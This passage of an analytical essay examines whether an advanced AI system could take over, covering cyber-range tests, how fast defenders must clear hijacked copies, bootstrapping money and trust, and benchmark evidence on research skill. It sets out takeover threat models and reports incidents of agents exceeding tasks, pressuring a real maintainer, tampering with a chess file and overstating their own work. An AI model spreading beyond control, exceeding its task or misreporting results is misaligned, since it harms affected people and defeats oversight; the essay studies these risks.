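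| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of that result.

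The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than it intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to intruders. It was also small and had no real users, and the goal was narrow. AISI has said that its simulated networks generally lack the active defenders of well-defended real ones, and that models are not penalised for setting off alerts.

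Low costs could make up for a much lower success rate. If only one attempt in 20 worked against a well-defended company, each success would cost about $3,400 at the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run. But each failure would give defenders a chance to notice. Controlling a company's network also wouldn't give an intruder control of the company, because the staff would still know who their managers are and the bank would still require the right signatures. Once somebody noticed the intrusion, engineers could take the machines offline and reinstall their software.

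### When owners respond

How much a system could keep would depend on how fast the owners reacted. Suppose a system is running copies of itself on hijacked computers, and the number of copies would grow by 10 per cent a day if nobody interfered. If defenders clear 5 per cent of them a day, the number doubles about every two weeks. If defenders clear 12 per cent a day, it halves about every five weeks. A fairly small change in the defenders' speed can therefore determine whether the system keeps spreading or dies out. Greater intelligence would help the system hide and spread, so defenders would have to work faster, though nobody knows by how much.

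AISI has had to respond this way itself. In August 2026 it disclosed that, during a test, AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By the start of October it could resume most of its work. Stopping the tests was simple because AISI was running them. But it introduced live monitoring only after the agents had acted, and those agents were not trying to survive a shutdown.

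As precautions, Davis wants conventional, well-understood programs to control the power grid and nuclear weapons, and he wants every machine to have an off switch that it can't block, connected to a small grenade if necessary. Such a switch works only if someone realises in time that it is needed and no copies of the machine's software are running elsewhere. Davis concedes that a foolish or malicious person might build a system that controls its own switch.

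Banks can also freeze accounts. A customer can complain and go to court over a mistaken freeze, but an AI system would need a person or company to do so on its behalf. Spreading the money over thousands of small accounts would lower the risk, but the system would have to recruit or invent thousands of account holders.

Defenders would also have AI systems. Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with everything staying as it was. In computer security, the companies with the strongest models usually don't let the public download them. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI thinks this gives defenders time to prepare with those models before similar abilities become freely available. That time would help against criminals who have to wait for the freely available models, but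 not if the strongest model were itself the attacker. A company that used copies of that model for its defence would need some assurance that the copies wouldn't help the attacker.

### Power that people hand over

The owners would have no reason to respond if the system never seized anything. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete the rest in normal capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. Banks would have no reason to freeze those firms' accounts just because their products were good.

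A commenter on Patel's essay adds that a human group has to combine the talents of different people, such as physicists who understand what technology could do and politicians who can get others to follow them. Thousands of nearly identical AI copies could have both kinds of talent and share the same goals. On this view, the fact that physicists don't run the world isn't reassuring, because such a system would resemble a nation more than a physicist. Patel gives some evidence that groups matter. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having lots of people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also says that average IQ predicts a country's success much better than individual IQ predicts a person's income. But rich countries can afford the schools and health care that raise test scores, which weakens this evidence.

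Whether people would give AI systems a comparable role depends on trust. Grace thinks this puts AI at a serious disadvantage, because nobody can yet verify a system's values, and an employer may prefer a slightly less able person whose motives are easier to judge. People could also refuse AI systems property, votes and positions of authority. But she sees a constant risk that very persuasive systems would convince people that AI systems are an oppressed minority, and that people would then willingly give them power.

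Convenience may be a more common reason. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post, recounts an interview in which Narayanan describes a future where chief executives leave most or all of the big decisions to AI. He also expects people to stay in control, which is compatible with this future as long as executives can check the decisions and reverse them. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day for a company and its managers review 20 of them at random. If five of the decisions are harmless separately but dangerous together, there is about a 90 per cent chance that the managers see none of them. They could review more, but then a competitor that reviewed less would act sooner.

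Delegation becomes a takeover only when people can no longer take the decisions back. A board can dismiss an AI manager if somebody else can run the company. But if the company supplies a city's electricity and has let go everyone who knew how to run the control room, the board may not dare. Many companies and ministries could end up in the same position through a series of individually sensible decisions. A system would need to be useful and trusted for years to gain control this way. A score far below the maximum might be enough for that, and even a system with the maximum score might fail if people distrusted it from the start.

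## Whether strength in one ability brings the others

Most of the objections so far are that an AI system might lack something, such as a fact, a pair of hands, a willing official or a bank account. Defenders generally reply that getting a missing input is just another problem that optimization power can solve. A system without money, for example, can find out how to earn some and then do so.

### Indirect reach

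Bostrom gives the best-known version of this reply in *Superintelligence*. A system's direct reach is what it can do with the abilities it already has. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building or acquiring others. People can't fly by flapping their arms, for example, but flight was always within their indirect reach because they could learn to build aeroplanes.

He applies similar reasoning to his six abilities. A system that excelled only at raising its own intelligence could keep doing so until it had the other five. Strategy alone might also be enough. A brilliant strategist that couldn't write software might position itself so that the best human programmers chose to improve it. A system gifted at hacking could steal money to pay the programmers.

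Indirect reach, however, has no time limit. Bostrom reasons that people have the same indirect reach as a superintelligence, as long as they can eventually build one. By that standard, the Moon was within reach of Stone Age hunters, although it took their descendants thousands of generations. A system attempting a takeover has opponents who can stop it before it gains the abilities it lacks, so it matters how long gaining them takes and what the system needs to begin.

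### What each step already needs

A system whose one outstanding ability is machine learning research could write better software for itself, sell work done with that software, and use the income to hire people to run experiments that it can't run alone.

| Step | What the system gains | What it must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Research to better software | A more capable version of itself | Computers, access to its own code, a way to tell an improvement from a fluke |
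| Software to income | Money | Customers, an account in somebody's name, work good enough to sell |
| Income to hired help | Hands and physical skill | Workers who trust it to pay, tasks it can explain and check |
| Hired help to experiments | Facts that nobody had recorded | Equipment, premises, time, a good idea of which experiment to run |

Models have already done some of the research step under supervision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes a model carrying out the late stage of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. The article also reports that Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major shifts in method, with people making a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Anthropic added that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which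 a system designs its own successor without human help. In both cases a company supplied the computers and could have stopped the work.

Models are also getting better at work that earns income. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports results from the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best model succeeded on 2.5 per cent of them in October 2025 and on 16.1 per cent in July 2026. But these projects were already specified for the models, whereas the models that had three days to start a real business found no customers.

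### Going round in a circle

The chain above contains several circular dependencies. Customers prefer suppliers with a track record, which suppliers build by serving customers. The system needs computers for its research, but it was going to pay for them with the income from that research. Saying that the system will solve these problems too is no answer when the solution requires what the system lacks.

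Borrowers do get out of the circle, usually by starting with a very small loan. A circle only shuts out an agent that has none of the input, because an agent with a little can use it to get more, provided that each round returns more than it consumes.

A toy calculation shows how much "a little" might be. Suppose each round of the chain has a fixed cost of $1,000, for things like rent and licences, and turns every dollar beyond that into $1.50. A system that starts with $3,000 breaks even, because 1.5 × ($3,000 − $1,000) = $3,000. After eight rounds, a system that started with $3,100 has about $5,560, while one that started with $2,900 has about $440, which is too little to cover the fixed cost of a ninth.

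If the fixed cost is F and each dollar beyond it becomes m dollars, the break-even starting amount is m × F / (m − 1).

| What each further dollar becomes (m) | Break-even start, with a fixed cost of $1,000 |
|---|---|
| $1.50 | $3,000 |
| $2 | $2,000 |
| $10 | $1,111 |
| $100 | $1,010 |

Optimization power raises m, so a better reasoner can start with less, but never with less than the fixed cost. It might also lower that cost, for example by renting somewhere cheaper, though not to zero if it has no way of affecting anything outside itself. The agent that can only switch a heater on and off makes no progress at any level of intelligence.

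Opposition matters more in this model than the starting sum. If people notice and take back 40 per cent of the proceeds each round, the return on each dollar falls from $1.50 to 90 cents, and the system loses money every round however much it starts with.

To get started, a real system would need at least one action that reaches people or other machines, computing power that nobody switches off in the meantime, and enough skill to gain at least as much from a round as it uses up. AI companies already give their models the first two, and hundreds of millions of people talk to those models. The circularity is therefore a good reason to doubt that an isolated program could get started, but a rather weak reason to doubt that an agent already at work could. Trust is harder to secure, because only people can supply it and they may withdraw it from every copy of a system at once.

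Some defenders expect m itself to rise as the system improves. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces AI that speeds it up further. Growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate increases with the quantity that is growing. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years.

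Genewein and colleagues also call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, because in finite systems something usually slows it down long before it could become infinite. They say nobody knows where that slowdown would start for AI research. Suppose each doubling needed experiments that took at least a month. From the fifth doubling on, growth would be exponential, at one doubling a month. That is still frighteningly fast, but people would have nearly two years to notice the first four doublings.

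### Whether the system would look outside its task

This assumes that the system seeks what it lacks, and Müller and Cannon doubt that a purely goal-directed system would. A chess program beats any human player, but cutting off its opponent's electricity is never among the options it evaluates. It has no information about electricity or the machine it runs on, and making it better at chess would only improve its choice of moves. Müller and Cannon call what a system treats as relevant its "frame", and they regard the ability to move between narrower and wider frames as an important feature of general intelligence.

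They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Calling both of them problem-solvers hides this difference, and a takeover clearly requires the general's kind of thinking.

The argument then turns to an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++. To be dangerous, the program would have to think of a plan like robbing a bank to bribe its opponent. But a program that can think of that could presumably also think that some things are more important than winning at Go, and it might then drop the goal. A system narrow enough to keep such a silly goal seems too narrow to take over the world.

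I don't think the first half of this applies to a system with a high Legg-Hutter score, because so many of the environments in that measure already reward going outside the apparent bounds of the task.

In a version of chess with one extra action that lets the player edit the board, an agent that considered only legal chess moves would miss the easiest win. If the extra rule takes 10 bits to describe, this environment has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary chess, but there are endless variations on it, and in most environments nobody tells the agent which of its actions matter. AIXI would consider editing the board because its hypotheses include every computable world from the start and its search covers every action it has. It is still limited by its list of actions, so an AIXI that could send only legal chess moves would have to win by playing chess.

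The second half concerns what the system would want. Häggström answers it by distinguishing two senses of "accessible": a system may be able to consider a thought without being likely to accept it. AlphaGo+++ can certainly consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility. But if "utility" means games of Go won, the statement is false, and intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods. Müller and Cannon would reply that "utility" needn't mean that. Even if they are right, and a very capable system might therefore decide against a takeover, it would still be able to carry one out.

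Models have also left the frame in practice. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, asked models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes tampered with the file that recorded the position instead of finding better moves, which is roughly what Müller and Cannon's chess program never does.

AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a more serious case, from a cyber test that AISI ran in July 2026. The task was technical, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and put pressure on its maintainer. AISI says that no harm resulted.

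AISI later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Its ability to recognize the harm therefore made no difference to its behavior, at least in that setting. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards and left internet access on, and newer Claude models attacked less. The incident is evidence that a model can broaden its view of a task to include people, but not that it is skilled at persuading them.

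### What a shared factor can show

If strength in one ability brought strength in the others, we could infer a good deal about a system's untested abilities from its results on existing tests. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call what the tests have in common the general factor.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), looked for the same pattern in 591 language models' results on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and found strong evidence of a general factor. But Burnell and colleagues, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) described the results of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one factor did.

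A shared factor doesn't show that one ability produces another. In a primary school, the children who read best also tend to run fastest because they are older, but extra reading lessons wouldn't make them run faster. Stronger language models have usually had more computing power, more data and more training of every kind, so their abilities could rise together for a similar reason.

A high score on the factor is also weak evidence of an ability the tests don't cover. Suppose a tested ability has a correlation of 0.9 with the factor, and an untested one, such as holding a coalition together, has a correlation of 0.3. If scores are normally distributed, a model two standard deviations above average on the factor is almost certain to be above average at the tested ability, but has only about a 74 per cent chance of being above average at the untested one. Until somebody devises a test for the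 second ability, nobody knows whether its real correlation is 0.3 or 0.9. Even a model that is above average at holding a coalition together might be bad at it, because the other models it is compared with might all be bad at it too.

Epoch AI uses a method called benchmark stitching to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and the gap between them determines the model's expected score. Genewein and colleagues consider this a sound basis for extrapolation. But the method assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale, so it can't show that this assumption is true.

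Epoch has also tested the models on its own office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Slightly older models had completed about two-thirds of what graders were looking for. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why models do better on benchmarks than on this work. Benchmark tasks are often easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark.

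### Uneven results in research

Some tests do show strong transfer. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games whose rules it has to discover by playing, so it resembles a small-scale version of the Legg-Hutter score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It turned each game into a compact set of logical rules. The model scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the setup also preserved its earlier reasoning. Since the setup can affect the score this much, a model's failure on another test may reflect the setup rather than a lack of ability.

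Research ability matters most for the chain, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models can invent something. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new method of post-training, the late stage in which a model learns to perform particular tasks well, and gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors. For comparison, Epoch used a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

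Adjusted for its slow speed, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. Fable's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and both described their methods as more original than they were. Newer models that evidently remembered the human paper still fell short of its results, which is evidence against the idea that a system can make up for a missing skill by looking it up.

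Yet a model from the same family, Fable, had set a record on another machine-learning task. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes the task, a contest to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Earlier models had mostly adjusted existing settings. Training takes seconds, so a model can try a huge number of ideas. The scoring ran each solution 200 times, which made a lucky result unlikely.

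*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) found that the best model, Opus 5.5, beat experts at designing experiments. The test fixed the research problem and had a separate AI write the code, so it measured only the choice of experiments and the conclusions drawn from them. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert on each task, and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt. The test had only eight tasks, and the true computing advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. Leading models' computing efficiency relative to the best experts had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

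Judging which research is worth doing seems to be harder. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with confident and clearly different scores. They estimate that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance.

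Someone tossing a coin for each pair would score at least 60 per cent about 4 per cent of the time. If 20 models all tossed coins, at least one would reach that score more often than not. Fable did better, at 69 per cent, on pairs that answered different research questions. Almost all the models tested were within two standard deviations of chance, and 92 pairs are too few to rank them reliably.

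One reader commented on *TASTE* that neither the researchers nor the model gave a considered opinion, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the model used very little computing. This is a fair criticism of the human standard, but it doesn't explain why the models fell so far short of it.

Hall and Myers (2026) found a similar result in political science. In their paper, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

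### Why training favours some abilities

Much of this pattern probably comes from training by trial and error, which is easiest where a computer can check the answer. A computer that grades a program in one second can grade 86,400 attempts in a day, while a strategy that takes a year to succeed or fail yields only one grade a year.

Anthropic chose its automated safety researchers' tasks with this in mind. The researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, each try to fix one known failure in a small model. They train it for about half an hour, check it against benchmarks and repeat. They aren't allowed to simply train it to imitate their own behaviour or a stronger model's. A benchmark measures whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's fallible judgement, whereas TASTE has no such benchmark.

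Human graders can do a computer's grading, but they make more mistakes. If a judge picks the better of two proposals 77 per cent of the time, right verdicts outnumber wrong ones by 54 percentage points instead of 100. Detecting the same difference then takes about 3.4 times as many verdicts (1 / 0.54²), which a developer could afford. Errors that all the graders share are worse, because the model learns to exploit them. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains of something similar in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He finds that the model solves extremely hard problems and is very good at pleasing an AI grader, but struggles to work out what its user wanted.

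Easy grading can't fully explain this, though, because the models failed Epoch's invention task even though it had clear numerical targets. Each experiment in that task was expensive, and improving on a strong method required a new idea.

AIXI has no training history that could favor some abilities over others. It applies the same prior and the same search to every environment, whether the task is programming or diplomacy. Its results still vary because some environments take longer to learn and some contain traps, but no ability lags because a developer found it hard to grade. The uneven abilities of today's models are therefore weak evidence about an agent that literally has the maximal score. For the same reason, a real system's benchmark results don't show that its abilities are as even as AIXI's.

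The comparison also makes AIXI look a little better than it should. Every environment in the Legg-Hutter score gives the agent a reward after each action, so in a sense every task is graded as the agent works. A system planning a takeover would get no such running score.

Developers can turn some kinds of judgement into checkable tasks. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025, asked for research proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of them with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched people in broad direction but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Developers could also train models on such comparisons, although a model might then learn what researchers tend to publish, which isn't always what they should have worked on. Developers have no comparable record of AI takeovers to train on.
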